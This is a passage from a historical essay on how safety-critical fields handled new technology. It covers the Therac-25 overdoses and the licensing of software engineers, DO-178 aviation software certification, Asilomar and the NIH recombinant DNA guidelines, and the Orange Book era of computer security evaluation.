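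The Tyler accidents began when the operator mistakenly typed "x" for X-ray, noticed that the prescription called for electrons, and quickly changed the letter to "e". The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program could miss a change made in that time. One part of the program then positioned the turntable for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's manuals did not explain, and reported that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator pressed a key to continue, as she had learned to do when the machine paused, and it fired again.

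Leveson and Turner report estimates of 16,500 to 25,000 rads for this patient, compared with about 200 for a typical single treatment. He died five months later. The same fault overdosed a second man in April, and he died three weeks later. Fritz Hager, the clinic's physicist, then worked with the operator until they could produce the malfunction at will. They found that it depended on how fast she typed; AECL's engineer had typed too slowly to reproduce it.

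The Therac-20 contained the same error that killed two men in Texas, but its protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance. A physicist at the University of Chicago had noticed that the machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it, because beginners edited the settings in unusual ways.

In 1985 an official of the US Food and Drug Administration said that much life-critical medical software came from small firms "resistant to or uninformed of" system safety and software engineering. AECL fits neither description well. It had sold machines with interlocks, and it knew about fault trees. It adopted an established method but exempted the software, the newest part of the machine. Leveson and Turner could learn almost nothing about the programmer or about how AECL managed its software, so its reasons must partly be inferred. The record is consistent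 with both a wish to save money and a belief that tested software does not fail.

Outside pressure was weak at first. In November 1985 the Canadian radiation authority asked AECL to make the machine shut down fully after a dose malfunction, so that operators could not continue by pressing a key. AECL instead cut the number of times they could do so from five to three. It did not act on a request for an independent check of the turntable's position. American law required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries. The FDA declared the machine defective after the second Tyler accident, and in February 1987, after the sixth overdose, American and Canadian regulators had AECL tell clinics to stop using it for routine treatment. AECL's final redesign included hardware protection against software errors. Leveson and Turner give most of the credit to the clinics' physicists, who found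 the faults, shared what they knew and formed a users' group.

Thirty years later, Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, found that engineers had corrected few of the underlying mistakes. They were still replacing hardware backups with software and treating a program as safe because it had worked in another machine. Leveson wrote that in every software-related accident she had investigated or read about, somebody had used a probabilistic risk assessment to argue that the accident could not happen. She also objected to putting a probability on a particular software flaw, because anyone who knew enough about the flaw to estimate its probability would know enough to fix it. Her complaint was therefore partly that engineers trusted an established method where it did not fit.

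### The licensing dispute

In 1993 Leveson and Turner predicted that more accidents like these would make certification of software engineers inevitable. Five years later Texas became the first American state to license software engineering as a separate discipline. Most states already restricted the title "engineer" and the right to offer engineering services. Speed, who had directed the Texas Board of Professional Engineers, explains in *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (1999) that the board feared these restrictions would become a hardship for the many people who called themselves software engineers. It wanted to give them a simpler route to a licence. No suitable exam existed, so applicants needed a relevant degree, at least 16 years of experience (12 with an accredited engineering degree) and nine references, five of them from licensed engineers.

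The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer scientists, announced its opposition to licensing software engineers in May 1999. Its council called licensing premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. In June 2000 the ACM left a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society, a rival body, because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to licensing. White and Simons (2002) explained in *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers* that the public would take a licence as a promise of reliable software, and that nobody yet knew enough to make that promise.

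Some of the ACM's reasons were about territory. *Not Now, Not Like This*, a defence of the council's decision, argued that traditional engineering was attracting relatively fewer people, and that bodies funded by licence fees would see programmers as a source of growth. It cited a Canadian case in which engineering associations sued a university for offering a software engineering programme outside its engineering college. This was a contest over jurisdiction in Abbott's sense, in which both sides had something to gain.

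But the article also argued on technical grounds that an architect's signature on a building design means something because the design can be checked against building codes, and programs had no such codes. The Texas board had told an ACM panel that it wanted to assure public safety, but the panel agreed that no test then available could do this.

Leveson co-chaired a second ACM task force that worked through the details. Knight and Leveson (2002), in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, reported the task force's unanimous conclusion that licensing would be neither practical nor effective. Every candidate for an American engineering licence first sat an eight-hour general exam that included fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. After legal challenges, the examiners used only multiple-choice questions, which Knight and Leveson thought could not test whether someone could build a safe system.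 They also saw no agreed body of knowledge for safety-critical software to base an exam on.

Their most damaging point was that most states exempted engineers who worked on their own employer's products from needing a licence, and such employees wrote nearly all safety-critical software. AECL's programmer was one of these employees.

Knight and Leveson also raised a more self-interested objection. American courts had refused to hear malpractice claims against software engineers because they were not licensed professionals. A licence would expose them to such claims, and insurance premiums in some professions ran as high as 50,000 dollars a year. Knight and Leveson feared that juries and insurers, rather than engineers, would come to decide what counted as good practice. Outsiders often impose standards in this way, so the profession was also defending its freedom from liability.

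The ACM's opposition is hard to explain as mere dislike of safety rules, because Leveson took part in the decision and had spent years urging software engineers to set standards of competence. Her task force identified assumptions in the licence that did not hold for software, and it proposed considering other measures, including government oversight, pressure from insurers and independent certification of the software itself.

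Two Rice University professors who had opposed the Texas licence wrote in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* that it had produced practically no effect, good or bad, after four years. No student had asked them about it, but they had renamed their software engineering course "software construction".

Supporters of licensing kept trying, and four organisations, including the Texas board and the IEEE Computer Society, developed a national exam, first given in 2013. Laplante, in *Safe and secure software systems*, expected at least ten states to require licences for certain software engineers by 2013, and probably all states within a few years. NCEES, the national council that runs the exams, counted 81 candidates in the first five sittings. In April 2017, the software exam had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering, according to NSPE's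 *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES discontinued the software exam after April 2019.

Too few people with software degrees were taking the general exam, and IEEE-USA considered it an obstacle for many competent engineers. But the British experience suggests that the exam was not the main problem. In Britain, software engineers could become chartered through the British Computer Society, and substantial experience could make up for a lack of training or even education. Trevor Burridge, a consultant writing alongside Speed, reported that after almost a decade only a small minority had applied, because employers did not ask for chartered status. An NCEES official similarly said of the American exam that it is hard to get people to take one when state boards are not regulating the profession.

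### Aviation software

Programmers have accepted much stricter control where they could not sell their product without it. An airliner cannot carry passengers until a government authority certifies it. Since the early 1980s, manufacturers have normally won approval for onboard software by following DO-178, a standard that industry and regulators wrote together through RTCA, an American aviation body. Regulators will consider other methods, but few manufacturers try them.

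Engineers first work out what could happen to the aircraft if a piece of software malfunctioned. They then give the software a level from A, where the result could be a crash, to E, where there would be no effect on safety. Under DO-178C, the 2011 version of the standard, level A software has to meet 71 objectives and level D only 26. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. For many of the level A objectives, someone other than the author has to do the checking.

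Level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false and one with only the second false. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024.

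DO-178 does not require developers to estimate the probability of a software error. The 1992 version explained that the available methods could not give figures trustworthy enough for the purpose. AECL's analysts had earlier assigned such probabilities. Aviation regulators dropped the part of risk assessment that did not fit software and kept the rest, which is a good response when an established method really does not suit a new field.

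The contrast with licensing is good evidence that outside compulsion is important, though aviation differed in other ways. Aircraft makers already employed safety specialists, and their competitors had to bear the same costs. DO-178 also applies to software and how it is developed, while a licence applies to a person, so a programmer could consistently support one and oppose the other. The ACM task force that rejected licensing included Michael Dewalt, an expert in certifying aircraft software.

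Leveson objects that nearly all standards for safety-critical software concentrate on whether a program meets its requirements, even though most software-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Their flight-control software, working as its designers had specified, had repeatedly pushed each plane's nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

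### Hoare's question

Tony Hoare, who had done as much as anyone to develop methods for proving programs correct, made the best argument on the sceptics' side. In a passage quoted in Surfing Complexity (2020), he recalled that in the 1970s it was reasonable to predict that unreliable components would severely limit the size of programs. Others had issued dire warnings about software in aircraft, hospitals and nuclear plants. Yet programs had grown enormously and mostly worked. Hoare set out to explain why in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996).

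According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, professionally written code contained roughly one to ten errors per 1,000 lines. At that rate, a program of ten million lines would contain 10,000 to 100,000 errors, any of which might be disastrous. But software errors could explain only about ten of the several thousand deaths that people had attributed to dependence on computers.

Hoare found the explanation in ordinary engineering. Companies managed design reviews and inspections rigorously, ran a wide range of tests for likely faults, and fixed errors in products already in use. Programmers also over-engineered, for example by adding checks for errors that should never occur. Hoare concluded that proof had played only a small direct part in large programs, though it had improved people's understanding of good practice.

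This is a strong case against making proof compulsory for all software. It is a weaker defence of people who reject safety engineering in general, because Hoare thought the techniques that worked were much like those of other modern engineers. The field had adopted much of what the Garmisch organisers wanted, without licences and, outside industries such as aviation, mostly without being legally required to. Pressure from customers who disliked unreliable programs was probably part of the reason.

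The low death count is also an imperfect measure of software safety because it reflects the protections around the software as well as the software itself. The Therac-20's software error never appeared in such a count because the hardware stopped the beam. A designer who removed that hardware because of the good record would have made AECL's mistake. A count of programming errors may also miss accidents in which a program correctly carried out a bad requirement.

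Fixing errors in software already in use works well when a failure only loses someone an afternoon's work. But the Therac-25's errors came to light when they injured patients, and fixing each one as it appeared did not make the machine safe. On a network, attackers may find the flaws before the maker does. Hoare's evidence supports learning from use where failures do little harm, but it gives no reason to do without the reviews, tests and safety margins that had made the programs reliable.

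## Recombinant DNA: biologists who adapted existing laboratory containment

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. By 1973 they could cut a gene out of one organism with an enzyme, splice it into a small carrier molecule called a vector, and put the vector into a bacterium, which copied the gene every time it divided. The vector was usually a plasmid, a ring of DNA that bacteria carry separately from their chromosome, or a virus that infects bacteria.

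The bacterium was usually *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), many strains of which live in the human gut. Biologists feared that somebody might swallow bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus, or a gene for antibiotic resistance, and that these genes would then spread. Nobody had seen this happen, but an organism that had begun to multiply outside the laboratory could not be recalled, whereas a software company can correct a faulty program.

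Yi (2025) traces the first dispute to Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, who planned to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into bacteria. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters and had contaminated early polio vaccines. Robert Pollack heard about the plan while teaching a course that Mertz attended, and in June 1971 he telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment that autumn, and his laboratory never carried it out.

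### Containment before recombinant DNA

By then specialists had spent more than 25 years learning to handle dangerous microbes. Much of their knowledge came from Fort Detrick in Maryland, the Army's centre for biological weapons research, where Arnold Wedum directed safety. According to the American Biological Safety Association, staff there reviewed the whole procedure, tested the equipment for leaks and rehearsed many times with bacteria they considered harmless before starting work with an infectious microbe. They also developed a range of safety cabinets to keep microbes away from workers.

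Kruse and Barbeito's *A History of the American Biological Safety Association* describes four indicators that Wedum used in 1966 to judge how dangerous a microbe was. He asked how many laboratory workers it had infected, how small a dose could infect a person, whether it spread from inoculated animals to their cagemates, and whether it appeared in an animal's urine or faeces. The federal Center for Disease Control also sorted disease agents into five classes. Measles virus was in class 2, for example, and smallpox in class 4, while the law kept class 5 agents out of the country.

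These precautions had a solid basis in experience. By 1975 Robert Pike, a microbiologist in Texas, had collected records of 3,921 infections caught in laboratories, 164 of them fatal. Only 18 per cent resulted from known accidents, so a laboratory could not protect its staff only by responding to spills and cuts.

Molecular biologists used little of this knowledge. Many had come from physics or chemistry, and few had much training in handling pathogens. Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the controversy, recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that they worked with viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into glass pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. He thought they worried more about staying ahead of their rivals than about the danger.

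In August 1971 James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, pressed the young NIH virologist Andrew Lewis to hand over samples of hybrid viruses. Lewis wanted anyone who received them to acknowledge the possible hazards and take precautions. NIH adopted his proposal for written agreements, but some researchers broke them.

In January 1973 Berg organised a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be an acceptable loss for progress against cancer. Watson replied that the victims might have nothing to do with the research, and that the National Cancer Institute should either pay for safety or declare the viruses harmless. Others feared that new facilities would use up research money. Concerns about cost and speed were already hindering precautions that everybody agreed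 were technically possible.

### The Berg letter

Later that year Herbert Boyer described at a conference how he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids and put them into *E. coli*. Biologists who heard him voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer, Cohen, Watson and six colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which became known as the Berg letter. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria or other hosts. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked NIH to set up an advisory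 committee and called for an international meeting.

Some scientists protested. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, found the letter pompous, and a word missing from the version in *Nature* made it seem to ban his long-standing work. Even so, the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that scientists universally observed the pause. Nobody inspected laboratories to confirm this, but no historian has found a clear breach.

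The pause is strong evidence that a field can adopt precautions without an accident or compulsion. It covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months, so it disrupted less research than a general halt would have. But Boyer and Cohen still gave up part of their lead in a highly competitive field.

### The Asilomar conference

About 150 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. Most were molecular biologists, and Berg had chosen whom to invite. Emmett Barkley, who ran environmental safety for the National Cancer Institute, attended, but Wedum did not. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended.

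A panel on plasmids and bacterial viruses proposed an elaborate system for classifying experiments. Anderson asked which of its members had experience handling microbes that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, feared that their recommendations would harden into law. Watson now wanted to end the pause without such detailed restrictions.

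A panel on animal viruses proposed that most experiments follow the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for moderate-risk tumour viruses. Lewis was the only member who also wanted to wait for safer vectors. The next day the panel changed its position and supported using both laboratory precautions and weakened organisms for work that put viral genes into bacteria.

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, did the most to win support for using weakened organisms. A laboratory could choose bacteria and vectors that could not survive outside it, so an escape would do little harm. The idea was not completely new, but it gave molecular biologists a safety task that suited their skills. Some of them stayed up that night designing a safer virus to use as a vector.

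On the third evening, lawyers explained how courts might treat a laboratory accident and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might have authority over the research. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to show they could finish the job themselves. The organisers worked through the night on a statement, and only four or five people voted against it. Cohen voted against it because he had not seen the final wording.

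In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded that most work could go ahead if containment matched the estimated risk. They wanted strict precautions at first, to be adjusted as evidence came in. They also admitted that molecular biologists did not usually study how bacteria infect people or survive in nature, and would need help from specialists who did.

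Existing methods only partly fit the problem. Wedum's indicators relied on infection records, which did not exist for organisms that nobody had made. The biologists could still borrow cabinets, airlocks and working procedures, because these block a microbe whatever genes it carries. Most participants saw the novelty of the work as a reason to be more cautious, not to skip established precautions.

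### The NIH guidelines

The NIH advisory committee first met the day after the Asilomar conference ended and adopted its conclusions as interim rules. The committee then spent more than a year writing its own guidelines. Most scientists who wrote to NIH about a July 1975 draft thought it was too lax. That December the committee compared three versions line by line, and NIH held a public meeting in February 1976. NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* notes that the guidelines Fredrickson issued on 23 June 1976 were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

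The Asilomar statement and the NIH guidelines each had four levels of physical containment. The table lists the main Asilomar precautions beside the nearest NIH level.

| Asilomar level | NIH level | Main physical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | P1 | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | P2 | Also no pipetting by mouth, restricted entry, and cabinets for work likely to put droplets into the air |
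| Moderate | P3 | Also gloves, cabinets for transferring material, and lower air pressure inside the laboratory |
| High | P4 | Also airlocks, showers and clothing changes, and treatment of all waste and exhaust air |

Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped organise Asilomar, acknowledged in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977) that none of this equipment was new and that laboratories had long used it for known pathogens. The committee also adopted the existing federal classes of disease agents unchanged. It banned experiments with DNA from agents in classes 3 to 5 and from tumour viruses of moderate risk. It also banned cloning genes for powerful toxins and releasing altered organisms into the environment.

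The scale for biological containment was new. For *E. coli* it had three levels:

- EK1 meant K-12, a laboratory strain that scientists had grown since the 1920s and that rarely settles in the gut, with vectors that do not spread easily.
- EK2 meant a further weakened combination of bacterium and vector. In laboratory tests, no more than one in 100 million bacteria could keep the foreign DNA alive outside special conditions.
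- EK3 meant an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

Roy Curtiss, a geneticist in Alabama, built the first approved EK2 bacterium and named it χ1776 for the American bicentennial. It needed a substance that is scarce in the gut to build its cell wall, and bile salts killed it. An early version had unexpectedly survived without that substance by making a protective coat, so Curtiss had to remove that ability too.

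Researchers then looked up the source of their DNA to find the required combination. For a mixture of DNA fragments from a bird, they needed P3 and EK2. If they first purified one harmless fragment to 99 per cent, they could lower either requirement by one level, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Primate DNA might carry viruses able to infect people, so it required P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. Nobody had yet produced an EK3 system, so only the few P4 laboratories could do this work.

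Combining physical and biological containment was good engineering because the two barriers are less likely to fail for the same reason. A worker who leaves a cabinet open does not make the bacterium inside any hardier. In the pressure-vessel example, by contrast, one faulty gauge could disable both controls.

NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft assessment of the rules' environmental impact, gave another reason for confidence. Foreign genes usually burden a bacterium. NIH calculated that if altered bacteria made up 90 per cent of a population but grew 10 per cent more slowly than their natural rivals, their share would fall to one in a million in 207 generations, or a little over a week at one generation an hour. But the reasoning fails if the new gene helps the bacterium, as a gene for antibiotic resistance does in a patient taking that antibiotic.

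The guidelines required each institution to set up a biohazard committee to certify its facilities, but practice sometimes fell short. A survey that Kruse and Barbeito described at a 1977 conference found that the University of North Carolina had tested only three of its 28 safety cabinets since installing them five years earlier. Nearly two-thirds of the cabinets had leaks in the filters that supplied clean air to the work surface, and a quarter had leaking exhaust filters. At the same conference, a Canadian virologist reported that a disinfectant recommended in the guidelines did not work against polio virus.

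That year a team in San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. Competition could still make compliance harder, even for people who broadly accepted the rules.

NIH could not fine or prosecute anyone, but it could withhold money. At first the guidelines bound only the researchers it funded. Other federal agencies later applied them to their own grant holders, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), but privately funded work was still not covered. Most American molecular biologists depended on federal grants, so they had to comply. The scientists had asked for rules before they were compelled to follow them, however, and the compulsion helped make their voluntary restraint last.

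### Who should decide? The Cambridge hearings

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. Mayor Alfred Vellucci supported them, and the city council held a packed public hearing on the day NIH released its guidelines. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard molecular biologist, defended the laboratory, and Singer explained the guidelines. George Wald, a Nobel prizewinner at Harvard, and the biologist Ruth Hubbard opposed it. Vellucci asked why a university should be able to impose a risk on its neighbours without their consent.

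After a second hearing in July, the council asked the universities to suspend P3 and P4 research on recombinant DNA for three months, and later extended the pause. The city manager appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business but no molecular biologists. For months they questioned scientists from both sides and studied the guidelines.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH rules, with the addition of a city committee to oversee the work, better training, and monitoring for escaped organisms. It also insisted that scientists alone should not decide which risks the public must accept. The council turned most of the board's advice into law in February, and private companies in the city had to comply too.

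The hearings weaken the claim that laypeople could not judge such a technical question. Residents could ask who would check a containment laboratory without knowing how to design one, and they reached a more moderate conclusion than the loudest scientists on either side. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the rules did not drive the industry away.

Other towns and states considered their own rules, and Congress debated several bills. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes Fredrickson's fear that conflicting local restrictions or an inflexible national law would stifle the research. Congress was too divided to pass a law, and NIH kept control.

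### The polyoma experiments and the looser rules

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH, set out to test one of the original fears directly. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory rodents. Tiny amounts infect mice, so even a slight transfer from bacteria should show up. The virus also does not appear to infect people. The guidelines required maximum physical containment for the test because it put DNA from an animal virus into *E. coli*.

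The biologists first needed to know how infectious the viral DNA was by itself. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel et al., 1979) showed that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus particles at infecting mice. Even so, injecting a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of a microgram was typically enough to infect a mouse. Mice that swallowed microgram quantities, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

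The team then spliced the complete polyoma genome into plasmids, put these into weakened *E. coli*, and gave the live bacteria to mice by feeding or injection. The mice did not become infected. The viral DNA was still functional, because it could infect mice once the researchers cut it out of the plasmid and injected it. In related experiments with a bacterial virus as the vector, some recombinants carrying two copies of the polyoma genome end to end did infect mice when injected, but they were far less infectious than polyoma itself.

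On this evidence, putting the virus's genes into bacteria made the genes less dangerous. But Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected in *Nature* in 1979 that the experiments had not assessed all the risks. Polyoma was only one virus, and its failure to escape from a bacterium is weak evidence about the safety of bacteria that make a hormone or a toxin.

The rules had begun to loosen before the polyoma papers appeared in 1979. Specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic strain. Some participants complained that summaries of the meeting gave too little attention to another danger, that plasmids could spread from K-12 to hardier bacteria. By then laboratories had done hundreds of experiments with no known harm.

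NIH relaxed its guidelines substantially at the end of 1978. After the polyoma results, it lowered most experiments with K-12 to P1 in 1980, and it relaxed the guidelines further in 1982. This broadly followed the Asilomar plan to start with strong controls and loosen them as evidence improved. The episode also shows the value of bringing in the right specialists. There had been evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was a poor coloniser, but the debate moved too fast for most participants to absorb it.

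### Responsible restraint or a way to keep outsiders away?

Admirers of Asilomar credit biologists with recognising a possible danger, stopping work and adopting controls before anyone was hurt, and the record supports this view. The biologists followed most of the established risk-management cycle. They identified hazards in advance, ranked them roughly, matched them with controls and revised the rules. They could not estimate probabilities, but they carried out the other steps anyway.

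*Science for the People*, a magazine of radical scientists, complained in *Gene Implantation* that the organisers had invited almost nobody but research directors. The magazine's supporters had sent the conference an open letter calling for a longer pause and public participation, but participants never formally discussed the letter.

Sheldon Krimsky, who had served on the Cambridge review board, argued in his history *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that the conference organisers had narrowed a broad social question to one of laboratory safety, which they were best placed to answer. David Baltimore had set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people when he opened the conference. Defining the problem this way was boundary work in Gieryn's sense, because it left scientists in charge.

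In *Molecular Politics*, Susan Wright compared British and American policy from 1972 to 1982 and described it as part of a struggle between interest groups over a valuable technology. She argued that scientists and companies had strong reasons to want looser rules, and that officials gave more weight to reassuring evidence than to remaining doubts. The first biotechnology companies did grow quickly in those years. But commercial pressure doesn't make the polyoma results wrong, and decades of experience with K-12 have supported the decision to relax controls on it.

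The omission of weapons was more serious. While Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, their government was secretly building a huge biological weapons programme that went on to use genetic engineering. Containment rules could not stop people who wanted to make a dangerous organism. NIH discussed deliberate misuse in its environmental assessment, but its guidelines dealt with accidents.

Both accounts can therefore be largely right. The biologists' wish to protect their autonomy gave them a reason to adopt safety controls, since outsiders would have been more likely to take over if they had not acted. Professional identity affected who wrote the precautions and which dangers they covered much more than it affected whether the biologists accepted them.

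### Asilomar as a model

Scientists have often tried to repeat Asilomar. In 2015 Berg and Baltimore joined a call to hold off on editing the genes of human embryos for reproduction, but three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from powerful technology, deliberately chose Asilomar for a conference on AI, where participants agreed on 23 principles. Neither these principles nor the voluntary commitments that AI companies made later had the backing of a public funder that, like NIH, could make them a condition of doing the research.

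Berg doubted that the model would work everywhere. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, he stressed that most of the scientists in 1975 worked in public institutions and could speak openly, with no company interests to protect. He advised researchers to involve the public early, because it would be too late once corporations dominated a field.

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The organisers invited ethicists, security specialists, artists and students as well as biologists, and put biological weapons and the use of AI in biotechnology on the programme. Participants drafted separate appeals, which they called entreaties, rather than trying to agree on one set of rules. Many participants backed an entreaty against creating mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Nobody had yet made such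 an organism, but one might evade immune systems and natural predators.

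## Internet security: government certification and the shift to patching

Computer security became its own field in the late 1960s, when time-sharing let many people use one computer at once. The US Air Force's Military Airlift Command mostly carried ordinary cargo and passengers but occasionally flew secret missions with the same aircraft and crews. It wanted one computer system to handle both, so people without security clearances would use a machine that held secrets. The Defense Department was the computer industry's most important customer, so it seemed well placed to make the industry adopt a formal method of assurance.

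### The Anderson report and the Orange Book

In 1972 a panel led by the consultant James Anderson told the Air Force that no existing system could safely do this. "Tiger teams", forerunners of the red teams that now test AI models, had broken into every system they tried. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) write in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* that the panel thought patching the holes would be difficult, expensive and probably futile. Developers of Multics, a time-sharing system designed with security as a goal, came to the same view after Air Force testers broke into it. Van Vleck explains in *B2 Security Evaluation* that correcting errors one at a time could never guarantee that none were left.

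The panel proposed a "reference monitor", a mechanism to check every attempt by a program to access data. It had to be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough for people to analyse completely. Designers could then focus their proofs and tests on this core, called a security kernel, instead of the whole operating system.

The Air Force paid for some of this research, but the money ran out in 1976. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recalls that some senior Air Force officials believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. The Defense Department then decided to grade the products that companies chose to build. It set up a centre for this within the National Security Agency in 1981. The centre published its criteria, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983 and revised them in 1985.

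The table lists the main addition at each grade, based on Chokhani (1992), and the number of evaluations Lipner counted. Some products went through evaluation more than once.

| Grade | Main addition | Evaluations completed, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | None counted |
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, and a record of what each user does | 32 |
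| B1 | Secrecy labels that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A design organised around security, with a formal model of the rules | 6 |
| B3 | A security core made as small and simple as possible | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical proof that the design obeys the rules | 4 |

The labels introduced at B1 defended against malicious programs as well as curious users. Suppose an officer with a secret clearance runs a useful program that contains hidden code. The program has the officer's permissions, so it could copy a secret file into one that anybody can read. The Orange Book therefore required the system to stop programs from reading anything above their own level or writing to anything below it.

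For A1, a company had to write a formal specification of its design and use an approved proof tool to show that the specification agreed with the security rules. It also had to use formal methods to search for covert channels, which are indirect ways of leaking information. For example, one program could keep the processor busy until a particular moment, and another could read that time as a signal.

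The proof covered the design but not the code. Robert Boyer and J Moore, specialists in automated proof, called this a travesty because the program might not follow the proved design. Peter Neumann, who worked on secure systems at the research institute SRI, replied that a proof of the code was worthless if the specification was wrong, and that products changed too fast for anyone to prove everything.

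The labour needed to prove code correct supports Neumann's position. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that specialists on one project that did prove its code managed perhaps two to six lines per working day. At that rate, one person would need between about 33 and 100 years to prove a kernel of 50,000 lines. Fewer than 200 people had the skill to do this work.

Evaluation was slow even without a proof of the code. Two or three government evaluators first reviewed a company's plans. A team of three to five then advised the company during development, and five to eight studied the completed design before the formal evaluation began. Blacker, a set of devices for protecting a military network, spent five years under evaluation before it received an A1 rating in 1991.

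By 1990 the centre was completing about five evaluations a year. The National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of a 1991 study, found that ratings often arrived after a newer product had replaced the one under evaluation. One member of the centre's staff told the study committee, "We don't speed things up." Many evaluators also had little experience of complex systems.

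Companies had helped to draft the criteria and thought they understood them, but the evaluators interpreted them more strictly. IBM expected a C2 grade for one of its products and got a C1, apparently because the product did not ensure that new files were free of old data. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the system too much, although a competitor had included it. Evaluators also demanded detailed design documents even at the lower grades. Some companies hired contractors to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but that their own programmers did not use.

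### Digital's secure VAX

Digital Equipment, a large American computer maker, conceived a system for the A1 grade in 1981. Its engineers designed a security kernel that would divide one of the company's VAX computers into several virtual machines, so that users at different secrecy levels could share the hardware. A study in 1982 found the project feasible, and a prototype was running by 1984. Customers did not begin full trials until late 1989.

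The project's developers reported that the trials were highly successful and that the kernel could earn an A1 rating. They admitted that they had never properly coordinated the proof work with the programming, and they had not finished the formal specification, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines. Digital cancelled the product in 1990, before it was rated.

Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, had served on the Anderson panel and believed in the method. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that there were too few buyers, and that cancelling the system was a better business decision than selling it at a loss. The VAX model it ran on was by then slower and more expensive than newer ones. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the usual way of connecting computers in an office, and potential customers complained. Many customers were also replacing shared computers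 with individual workstations. Digital had plans to deal with these problems but did not expect sales to repay the cost.

Government rules shrank the market further. American export controls on systems graded B3 or A1 would probably have blocked many sales, even to close NATO allies. Writing on a security mailing list while at Secure Computing, Smith (1998) blamed rising costs, evaluation requirements and expected export problems.

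Honeywell's experience supports Lipner, though he was defending his own decision and some of his colleagues thought there were enough buyers. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 rating, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell considered a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent compared with a B3, so it gave up on further proofs.

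The lack of buyers was therefore the immediate reason for the VAX cancellation. Slow evaluation cannot have been the whole explanation, because Digital spent most of the nine years on design and development. But the high grade did contribute to the delay, which made the product less attractive. A smaller market then raised the cost of each copy. MacKenzie and Pottinger call this a vicious circle, and it affected the whole market for highly secure systems.

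The government could have broken the circle by buying only rated systems, but agencies often bought whatever was available and compatible with their existing systems. The National Academies committee examined 30 federal requests for bids from 1989 and found that five had no stated security requirements. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because none on sale met it.

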